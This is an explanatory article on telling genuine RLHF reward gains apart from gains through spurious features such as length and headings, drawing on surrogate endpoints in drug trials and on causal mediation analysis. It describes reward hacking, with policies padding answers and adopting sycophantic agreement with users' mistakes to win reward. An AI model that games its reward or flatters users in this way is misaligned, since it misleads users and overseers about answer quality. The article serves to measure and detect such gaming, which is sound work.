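# How to tell whether reward gains in RLHF come from better answers or from spurious features

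## How reward can rise without better answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. It is now one of several training stages, along with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

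People cannot grade every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. This training normally raises the scores. The answers may score higher because they are more often correct or fit the question better. They may also score higher because they are longer or have more headings and bullet points, if the reward model favours these features whether or not the answers are better. The two cases can look identical on a chart of reward against training time.

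### The training loop

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and the first step is to collect human comparisons of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early and much-copied system. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

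The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. To fit it, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ at

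$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

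The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. The loss also reflects which answers people preferred, but not why. If the preferred answers in the data were both more accurate and longer, a reward model can lower its loss by tracking accuracy, length, or a mixture of the two, and length is much easier to compute from the text.

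In the last stage the language model, now called the policy because it acts as a rule that turns prompts into answers, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most developers do not maximize the bare score. They maximize the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

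where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and the number $\beta$ sets its strength.

The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into nonsense, but it does not depend on whether an answer scores highly for a good reason or a bad one. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one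 by about 7 to 1. The ratio is the same whether the extra 0.2 came from a correct fact or from a row of headings. Actual runs stop short of this optimum (in one of the paper's experiments, the policy's response levelled off at about half of what the formula implies), but that does not separate good reasons from bad ones either.

### From an update to a reward

A training update changes the policy's weights, which changes many features of its answers at once. A feature is any property that someone can count or judge, such as the number of words or whether the facts are right. Each feature may affect the reward, and some also affect how good the answer is for the person who asked. A pathway is a chain of effects from the update to the reward, for instance through length.

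The reward model's only input is the prompt and the text of the answer, so quality can affect the reward only through features of the text. Designers want the reward to rise through intended features, such as correctness, which also raise quality. A spurious feature raises the reward without raising quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists some common examples: length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and words copied from the question.

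Anyone who suspects such a feature faces four questions, and people often take an answer to one of them for an answer to another.

1. Does the reward model respond to the feature? To find out, one changes the feature in an answer, keeps the rest fixed and compares the two scores.
2. Did the policy change the feature? This takes a comparison of answers from before and after training.
3. How much of the reward gain ran through the feature? This depends on the size of the change in the policy's answers as well as on the reward model's response.
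4. Did quality rise? The reward cannot settle this, and someone has to judge the answers by other means.

A feature that the reward model responds to strongly may still account for little of the gain in reward if few answers contain it. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, only 3% of the trained policies' answers included a list of external resources, so these lists could explain little of the policies' average score, however many points a reward model gave for them.

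A feature can also spread although the reward model does not respond to it at all. To a first approximation, a small update changes the average amount of a feature $f$ by

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta \,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and the covariance runs over different answers to the same prompt. A positive covariance requires only that the feature turn up more often in answers with high scores. Suppose that answers with headings also tend to contain bold type. A reward model that responds to headings alone will then cause bold type to spread too. Someone who counts bold words before and after training will see a clear rise, blame the reward model's taste for bold type, and be wrong.

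Answers can improve even when part of a reward gain is spurious. For example, one update can teach the policy both to add headings and to make fewer mistakes. Reward can also rise when neither answer quality nor any suspected spurious feature has changed, because the policy has learned to use a feature that nobody suspected.

### Long answers that inform and long answers that pad

Whether a feature such as length is spurious depends on what it adds to the answer. Suppose someone asks whether a dog may have ibuprofen. The short answer is no, because ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs. One 80-word answer adds the signs of poisoning and tells the owner to phone a vet at once if the dog has already swallowed a tablet. Another pads the same verdict to 80 words by praising the question, remarking that many owners wonder about this, repeating the verdict and wishing the dog well. The extra words in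 the first could save the dog, but a reward model that adds points for each word raises both scores equally.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) used two instructions for its experiments, one asking for trivial detail and tangential anecdotes and the other for elaboration that strengthens the central argument. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes from earlier work that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects how informative the answers are. Removing every effect of length on reward would therefore also remove some of the credit that informative answers deserve.

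*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more careful target. Reward may vary with length in general, but length should make no difference once correctness is held fixed. The experiment compares a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school mathematics questions. This target suits arithmetic, where readers mostly want a correct answer. It would not suit the question about the dog, where both long answers are correct but one is far more useful. A test that holds only correctness fixed would count reward for the useful details as bias.

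Whether a feature is spurious depends on the prompts, how the policy uses the feature, and what the designers mean by quality. For example, numbered steps help someone following a recipe but are out of place in a letter of condolence. Many features are only partly spurious because they help readers somewhat, but the reward model rewards them more than that help justifies.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and rent

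The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. To check whether answers improve as it rises, developers need a second score, the gold reward, which they trust more and which training does not maximize. It can be the verdict of a stronger model or of human judges. The proxy stands in for the gold reward much as a laboratory marker (a surrogate endpoint) stands in for patients' health in a drug trial.

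Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a setup that later experiments have borrowed. Because human labels are expensive, they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies. They defined the large model's score as the true, or "gold", reward, so they could track both scores throughout. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early and gave no better gold reward for the same distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

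This pattern is called over-optimization, and it differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimization, as Lambert explains, the policy does improve at the task it was set, but high scores on new prompts don't show that its answers are better, because the score measures the wrong thing.

The gap between the two scores also has a name. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow the word rent from economics, where it refers to income that no matching value backs. They define the rent of an answer as

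$$\rho = z_p - z_g,$$

where $z_p$ is its proxy reward and $z_g$ its gold reward. Raw scores from two reward models have different zeros and different units, so subtracting one from the other would mean nothing. The researchers first put both on a common scale, on which one unit is one standard deviation among a fixed set of reference answers.

An invented example shows the bookkeeping. A cooking assistant goes through RLHF, with these averages before and after:

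| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gold reward | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Rent | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Bullet points per answer | 2 | 10 |

Suppose that each bullet point adds 0.05 to the proxy reward and 0.01 to the gold reward, whatever else the answer contains. The eight extra bullet points then account for 0.40 of the proxy gain and 0.08 of the gold gain. The difference, 0.32, is proxy reward gained through bullet points without a matching gain in gold reward. It makes up a little over half of the total gap of 0.60, and the other 0.28 came from unidentified features. The assistant did learn to raise its reward by adding bullet points, but its answers also improved.

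Wang and colleagues also compute the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match, which they call the capture index. In the example it is 1 − 0.4/1.0, or 0.6. In their experiments with small open models it ended between 0.41 and 0.66, and the gold reward levelled off without collapsing. Their results also show that intuition is a poor guide to which features are spurious. Closing summaries look like padding, and they were among the features that distinguished answers with high rent. In most set-ups, deleting them lowered the gold reward by more than the proxy reward, which means the proxy had under-rewarded them.

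Rent, the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't match, is only as reliable as the gold reward used to measure it. If the proxy and gold reward models both score confident prose too highly, both rewards will rise together and rent will stay at zero, even though the answers are no better.

### Goodhart's law

Over-optimization is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better up to the lengths in the training data but no better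 beyond them. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Spurious features belong mostly to the causal and extremal variants, and Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both.

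The regressional variant can produce rent even when no spurious feature is to blame. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, answers whose proxy reward is two points above average have a gold reward that is, on average, only one point above average. In this model, a higher proxy reward always goes with a higher expected gold reward, so a gold reward that falls while the proxy reward climbs needs another explanation, either noise that breaks the model's assumptions or one of the other variants.

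## Drug trials in which the marker improved and the patients did not

Medicine has a longer record than machine learning of measures that improved when the outcomes they stood for did not. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes thousands of patients and several years, while testing whether it lowers cholesterol takes a few hundred patients and a few weeks. Developers and regulators therefore often judge a drug by a marker such as cholesterol (a surrogate endpoint). For some drugs, later trials measured both the marker and the outcome, and found that the marker improved while patients did worse.

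### Encainide and flecainide

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those who have many die suddenly more often than those who have few, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. Encainide and flecainide did this well. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was the first trial large enough to settle whether suppressing the beats also saved lives.

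According to the trial record on Veeva, a clinical-trials database, 27 centres began randomizing patients in June 1987. Before randomization, each patient took the drugs in an open trial period, and only those who responded went on to receive a drug or a placebo. The marker had therefore already improved in everyone who took encainide or flecainide in the main comparison.

The institute stopped both drugs in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch reports. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, the problem the drugs were supposed to prevent, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 and 5, respectively.

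The investigators wrote that they did not know the mechanism. Cardiologists usually explain the deaths by noting that these drugs slow electrical signals in the heart muscle. In a heart that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm. If so, the drugs suppressed many harmless extra beats but caused a few lethal disturbances. Fainting, heart failure and survivable rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these milder complications gave no warning of the deaths.

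### Torcetrapib

Heart attacks are less common in people with high HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind) and more common in people with high LDL cholesterol. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles, so a drug that blocks CETP should raise HDL and lower LDL. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib did both, to a degree no earlier drug had matched.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes ILLUMINATE, the trial that ended torcetrapib's development. All 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. But the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than in those taking atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58%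 higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%).

Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, after the trial's safety board counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without. Earlier that week, according to Patient Care Online, an executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval. The harm was small in absolute terms, which Psaty and Lumley, in *Surrogate End Points and FDA Approval*, put at 12 extra cardiovascular events and 3 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. They argue that if the drug had reached the market based on its HDL results, doctors' voluntary reports of side effects would never have revealed a difference of that size.

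Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* (Funder, 2009) reviews laboratory experiments in which the drug made human adrenal tumour cells secrete aldosterone. Tests showed that a related molecule could do this without blocking CETP, so the hormone rise was a side effect of torcetrapib's own chemistry.

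Showing that this side effect had killed people was harder. Raised blood pressure was the obvious explanation, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises died less often than patients with smaller ones. Barter and colleagues did find more deaths among patients whose potassium had fallen further, which fits an excess of aldosterone. Both comparisons group patients by what happened after they took the drug, so randomization no longer guarantees that the groups were alike to begin with. Barter and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was unknown and that blocking CETP might itself be harmful.

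### A harmful side effect or a marker that does nothing

ILLUMINATE left open whether a CETP blocker that didn't raise aldosterone would help patients. It should if raising HDL prevents heart attacks and aldosterone had merely cancelled the benefit. But if HDL only accompanies good health without causing it, raising it would do no good, however safe the drug was.

An early hint came from separate trials in which researchers scanned the artery walls of patients on torcetrapib and found no slowing of the disease. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review from 2014, also argues that the drug's side effect, a rise in blood pressure, would have had to cause all the extra deaths and cancel the large benefit that the HDL theory predicted. The review's arithmetic is rough because it adds percentages, but a modest rise in blood pressure is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

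Later drugs gave better evidence because they changed the markers in different combinations. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by 31–40% without changing LDL, and *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports no benefit to patients. It did not raise blood pressure, so that side effect could not have hidden a benefit. Anacetrapib raised HDL and lowered LDL. In its outcome trial, REVEAL, researchers followed 30,449 patients for a median of 4.1 years and found fewer major coronary events. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* credits the benefit to a fall in apolipoprotein B, a protein that LDL and similar particles carry. Evacetrapib also lowered LDL but showed no benefit, perhaps because its trial lasted only about half as long as REVEAL.

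Mendelian randomization relies on the fact that people inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that weakens CETP is like running a lifelong trial of a CETP blocker. According to *Unravelling HDL*, people with such variants have higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, note that genetic analyses of CETP alone have reproduced none of torcetrapib's harms, which suggests that blocking CETP did not cause them. Among the other proteins that changed in patients' blood during ILLUMINATE, they identified four whose changes would be expected to raise blood pressure.

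Torcetrapib therefore probably failed because a side effect unrelated to CETP harmed patients and the large rise in HDL brought little or no benefit to offset that harm. ILLUMINATE alone could not have separated these two causes. Researchers also needed evidence from drugs and genetic variants that changed HDL, LDL and blood pressure independently of one another.

Even good genetic evidence does not guarantee that changing a marker will help patients. Lipoprotein(a) is a blood particle that genetic studies link to heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78% in more than 8,300 patients but had no effect on cardiovascular events. The cardiologist Kausik Ray still called the particle a cause of disease in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. He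 suggested that lowering it might help only some patients, or only after longer treatment.

LDL has a much stronger record. Ray counts five biological pathways by which lowering LDL has helped patients. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that inclisiran, another LDL-lowering drug, also reduced cardiovascular events in the first results from a large trial, released later in November 2026. A side effect peculiar to one drug cannot explain a benefit that recurs across drugs with different mechanisms. Statisticians use the same reasoning when they ask whether treatments' effects on the marker predict their effects on the outcome across many trials (trial-level surrogacy).

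### Ezetimibe, where the doubts were wrong

People can also distrust a marker too much. Ezetimibe stops the gut from absorbing cholesterol. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 2002 because it lowered LDL cholesterol about 17% more than a placebo in 12-week trials. According to Psaty and Lumley, annual sales of ezetimibe and a combination pill had reached $5 billion by 2007, although nobody had shown that the drug prevented heart attacks.

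In January 2008 the makers of ezetimibe released the results of ENHANCE, a two-year trial with 720 patients. LDL fell by 58% in patients who took ezetimibe with a statin and by 41% in those who took the statin alone. The main measure was the thickness of the artery walls in the neck. The walls thickened slightly faster with ezetimibe, but the difference was not significant. Many people concluded that lowering LDL in this way did nothing useful. Psaty and Lumley were more careful. They wrote that wall thickness is closer to a heart attack than LDL is, but that it is also a surrogate, so a drug's effect on wall thickness might not match its effect on heart attacks.

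The IMPROVE-IT trial, reported in 2015, followed about 18,000 patients who had recently been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina. Over seven years, 32.7% of patients on ezetimibe and a statin had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 34.7% of those on a statin alone. The benefit was modest, and death rates did not differ, but ezetimibe's effect on LDL had correctly predicted the direction of the result, unlike its effect on artery wall thickness.

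The same mistake is possible in RLHF. When reward rises and a second score does not, the second score may be the flawed measure. For instance, a judge that checks only arithmetic would not detect that the policy explains its steps more clearly.

### Four ways for a marker to fail

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) diagrams four ways a marker can mislead. Each has a counterpart in RLHF, where the training update is the treatment, reward is the marker and answer quality is the outcome.

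| What goes wrong | With a drug | In RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome | Dalcetrapib raises HDL, which by itself does not prevent heart attacks | The policy pads its answers, and reward rises because good answers in the preference data tended to be long |
| The disease does harm along several paths, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the marker | A drug lowers LDL but leaves high blood pressure, another cause of heart attacks, as it was | The policy learns to write more clearly, but makes as many factual errors as before |
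| The treatment works along a path that bypasses the marker, or the marker is insensitive to it | Ezetimibe prevents some heart attacks without a visible effect on wall thickness | The policy adds useful closing summaries, and the reward model gives them too little credit |
| The treatment has effects that have nothing to do with the disease process | Torcetrapib raises aldosterone | Training for a friendlier tone also makes the policy agree with users' mistakes, and reward does not fall |

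These failures call for different checks. To detect padding, someone can lengthen an answer without improving it and see whether the reward model's score rises. The same test would not catch a friendlier policy that has started to agree with users' mistakes, if such agreement doesn't affect the score. Only a separate measure of quality can reveal that harm. The consequences also differ. A policy that writes more clearly but no more accurately has still improved, though perhaps by less than its reward suggests, while one that adds under-rewarded summaries has improved by more than its reward suggests.

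### The Prentice criterion

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a marker can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each group of a trial and still mislead about the treatment's effect, because the relation between marker and outcome may differ between the groups. In a trial of the drug finasteride, for example, fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were of the dangerous kind. A count of cancers would therefore exaggerate the benefit and could hide a rise in deaths. For the same reason, a reward model whose scores closely match human judgments on answers from before training may match them much less closely on answers from after it.

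In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Write $T$ for the treatment, $S$ for the marker and $Y$ for the outcome. The Prentice criterion requires that

$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S).$$

In other words, once a doctor knows a patient's marker, learning which treatment the patient took adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. To check this, statisticians fit two regressions:

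$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T] = a + bT, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, T] = a' + b_S T + cS.$$

Here $b$ is the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome, and $b_S$ is the difference that remains between treated and untreated patients with the same marker. If the criterion holds, $b_S$ is zero. In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin turned the comparison into a single number, the proportion of treatment effect explained:

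$$\text{PTE} = 1 - \frac{b_S}{b}.$$

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by four percentage points overall, but by only one point among patients with the same marker level. The PTE is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023), Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues explain that anything that affects both the marker and the outcome, such as a patient's general health, can distort $b_S$ and so weaken this check. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups alike at the start, and the marker arises after treatment.

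In RLHF, the criterion would require answers with equal reward to be equally good, whether the policy wrote them before or after training. Comparing such answers is useful because if the later ones are worse, training has changed something that affects quality and that the reward does not measure.

The optimal policy for a KL-penalized reward meets the Prentice criterion on every prompt, even if the reward model gives high scores to padding and quality barely rises with reward. This is because two answers to the same prompt that have equal reward keep their original odds relative to each other, so the average quality at each level of reward doesn't change. Besides checking the criterion, a developer therefore needs to know how much better high-reward answers are.

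### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians speak of a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a marker, improving the marker is good for patients, and the treatment nevertheless harms them. An invented drug, loosely modelled on those in CAST, shows how this can happen. Let $A$ be the share of patients with arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats), and suppose that without the drug

$$\text{risk of death} = 0.02 + 0.08A.$$

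Half of the untreated patients have arrhythmias, so the average risk of death among untreated patients is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6.0%. The drug cuts the share of patients with arrhythmias to 0.2. If it did nothing else, the average risk would fall to 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.036, or 3.6%. But the drug also directly adds 0.05 to every patient's risk, which brings the average to 8.6%. Among 1,000 patients, the drug prevents 24 deaths by suppressing arrhythmias and causes 50 in other ways, so deaths rise from 60 to 86.

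The Prentice criterion detects the problem if deaths were recorded. Among patients with the same arrhythmia status, those on the drug have a risk of death five percentage points higher, so $b_S$ is 0.05. The whole effect $b$ is 0.026, so the PTE is 1 − 0.05/0.026, or about −92%. If the direct harm were only 0.01, the drug would save lives overall and the PTE would be about 171%. Despite its name, the PTE is not a true proportion, because it can fall outside 0 to 100% when the direct effect and the effect through the marker have opposite signs.

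The paradox can also arise when the drug has no direct effect on survival. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give an example with two kinds of patient whom doctors cannot tell apart. For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of being free of arrhythmia from 2% to 99%, but this barely changes their survival rate, which is 98% with arrhythmia and 99% without. The other 30% always die if they have arrhythmia and survive 98% of the time if they do not. For them, the drug lowers the chance of being free of arrhythmia from 98% to 79%. Across all patients, the share without arrhythmia rises by 62 percentage points, while survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

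The paradox arises because the hidden difference between patients determines both how the drug affects the marker and how much the marker affects the outcome. Yin and colleagues show that the paradox cannot occur if the marker's average effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold that researchers can calculate from trial data. Knowing only that the average effect is positive is not enough to rule the paradox out.

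Prompts can differ in the same way as patients. Suppose an update raises reward a lot on small talk, where a higher score means little for the user, and lowers it slightly on medical questions, where a lower score often means a dangerous mistake. Average reward will rise, but average quality may fall, even if higher reward goes with higher quality on both kinds of prompt. Developers can check for this by comparing reward with quality separately for each kind of prompt.

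### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's marker can be a cause of the outcome. LDL builds up in artery walls, so lowering it prevents heart attacks. But raising a reward score would not make the answer being scored more useful, because the reward model computes the score from the finished answer. Reward and quality are related because both depend on the text.

It therefore makes no sense to ask how much of an improvement in answer quality passed through the reward. A PTE with reward as the marker measures only how well reward predicts quality. Separating direct from indirect effects requires examining features of the answers, such as accuracy and length.

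In RLHF, a developer can also remove the headings from a trained policy's answer and have the reward model score it again within seconds, or have the old and new policies answer the same prompts. Medicine doesn't allow such direct comparisons. Doctors can't return HDL to its old level in a patient on torcetrapib while leaving everything else in the body unchanged, and researchers have to infer from other people how a patient would have done without the drug. Rescoring the edited answer shows how the edit changed the reward, but not whether it made the answer worse for the reader.

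## Splitting a reward gain into direct and mediated parts

A developer who can edit an answer and rescore it can also estimate how much of a reward gain was mediated by one feature. Epidemiologists use causal mediation analysis to make the same kind of estimate for the effects of drugs and exposures, and its definitions apply to RLHF almost unchanged.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses a standard example, the contraceptive pill, to separate direct from indirect effects. The pill may promote blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots too. Pregnancy is the mediator here, a variable on a pathway between a cause and its effect. A trial that only counts clots measures the total effect, which is the sum of the pill's direct effect and its indirect effect through pregnancy. This sum could be close to zero even if both parts were large.

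In RLHF the treatment is the switch from the old policy to the new one, the outcome is reward, and the mediator is a feature of the answers, such as length. The indirect effect is the part of the reward gain that runs through length, and the direct effect is the rest. The word "direct" can mislead, because the reward model sees only text, so the direct effect must run through other features of the text. Aalen, Røysland and colleagues (2012) likewise argue in *Causality, mediation and time* that effects in medicine look direct only until someone works out the steps in between. A large direct effect therefore does not show that answers improved, since it may come from another spurious feature, such as bold type.

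### Four rewards and three parts

The split requires four average rewards. Write $R_{ij}$ for the average reward of answers that take their length from policy $j$ and everything else from policy $i$, where 0 is the old policy and 1 the new one. $R_{00}$ and $R_{11}$ are then the rewards of ordinary old and new answers. $R_{01}$ is the reward of old answers at the new length, and $R_{10}$ that of new answers at the old length. The definitions are:

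$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= R_{11} - R_{00} \\
\text{pure indirect effect} &= R_{01} - R_{00} \\
\text{pure direct effect} &= R_{10} - R_{00} \\
\text{interaction} &= R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}
\end{aligned}
$$

The pure indirect effect is the change in reward when only the length changes to its new value, and the pure direct effect is the change in reward when everything except the length changes. The interaction is the additional effect of changing both together, so the three parts always add up to the total effect.

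The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the idea of a "pure" effect in a 1992 paper. In 2001, Pearl gave general formulas that do not assume linear relationships. In 2013, Tyler VanderWeele separated out the interaction as its own part. *Multiple Mediators* (De Stavola, 2014) presents this result alongside the older two-part splits.

Suppose that an old policy writes 200-word answers and a new one writes 400-word answers, with these average rewards:

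| | At the old length | At the new length |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| New answers | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The total effect is 1.0. Lengthening the old answers by 200 words raises the reward by 0.5, which is the pure indirect effect. Changing everything but the length raises it by 0.3, which is the pure direct effect. The remaining 0.2 is the interaction, which arises because the extra 200 words add 0.5 to the reward for an old answer but 0.7 for a new one. Perhaps the new policy also learned to use headings, and the reward model scores headings higher in long answers.

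The interaction would be zero if the reward were a sum of two terms, one depending only on length and the other only on the rest of the answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same formulas to components inside language models, proves this and bounds the interaction for smooth functions. The bound is proportional to the size of the change in the mediator times the size of the change in everything else, so the interaction should usually be a smaller share of the gain early in training, when both changes are small, than at the end of a long run.

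### Whether length accounts for 50% or 70%

In the example, the share of the gain that came from length depends on how the interaction is counted. De Stavola writes out both splits. Counting the interaction as part of the direct effect here gives 0.5 direct plus 0.5 indirect, so length accounts for 50% of the gain. Counting it as part of the indirect effect gives 0.3 direct plus 0.7 indirect, so length accounts for 70%.

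Authors use the term "natural indirect effect" for both figures. Pearl holds the treatment at its old value while the mediator changes, which gives 0.5. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) holds the treatment at its new value, which gives 0.7. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also use the term for the larger figure, and warn in a footnote that Pearl uses it differently. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls 0.5 the pure natural indirect effect and 0.7 the total natural indirect effect.

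Pearl's natural direct effect (0.3) and natural indirect effect (0.5) add up to 0.8, although the total effect is 1.0. Pearl shows that the two add up to the total in linear models, but in general the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of switching back. Here, switching everything but the length from new to old lowers the reward from 1.0 to 0.5, a direct effect of −0.5. The total is therefore 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0.

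The old policy would have gained 0.5 if it had only written longer answers, and the new policy would lose 0.7 if its answers went back to their old length. The loss is the relevant number for someone who plans to remove the reward for length. Pearl describes a similar decision for a drug company. A drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. Before removing the side effect, the company needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. That is the pure direct effect, which is 0.3 in the RLHF example. That number would not exactly predict the result of retraining, because a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may change in other ways.

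In extreme cases, the choice can change the mediated share of the gain from none to all. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so both pure effects are zero and the whole benefit is interaction. The same would happen if a reward model rewarded closing summaries only in long answers, and one update taught the policy to write both summaries and longer answers. The four rewards might be 0, 0, 0 and 1.0, so length would account for either none of the gain or all of it.

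The interaction can also be negative. Suppose that either longer answers or clearer ones bring the reward close to a ceiling. The old answers score 0 at the old length and 0.8 at the new length, while the new answers score 0.7 at the old length and 1.0 at the new length. The interaction is then 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.8 + 0, or −0.5. Length accounts for 80% of the gain when measured on the old answers, but 30% when measured on the new ones. A developer who only shortened the new answers would find a loss of 0.3 and might dismiss length as a minor cause, although lengthening the old answers would have produced most of the gain.

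Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the mediated interaction term, often treated as a nuisance, can carry useful clinical information. In RLHF, it shows whether the reward for a feature depends on what else the policy has learned. Once someone has the four rewards, they can report all three parts without further measurements, and readers won't have to guess which definition a percentage uses.

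### What the gold reward adds

None of these figures shows whether the extra length was worth having. For that, the developer has to measure the gold reward of the same four sets of answers. Suppose that it is 0 for the old answers at either length and 0.25 for the new answers at either length. With both rewards on a common scale, each part of the proxy gain has a counterpart in the gold gain, and the difference between them is rent:

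| Part of the gain | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect, through length | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pure direct effect | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Interaction | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

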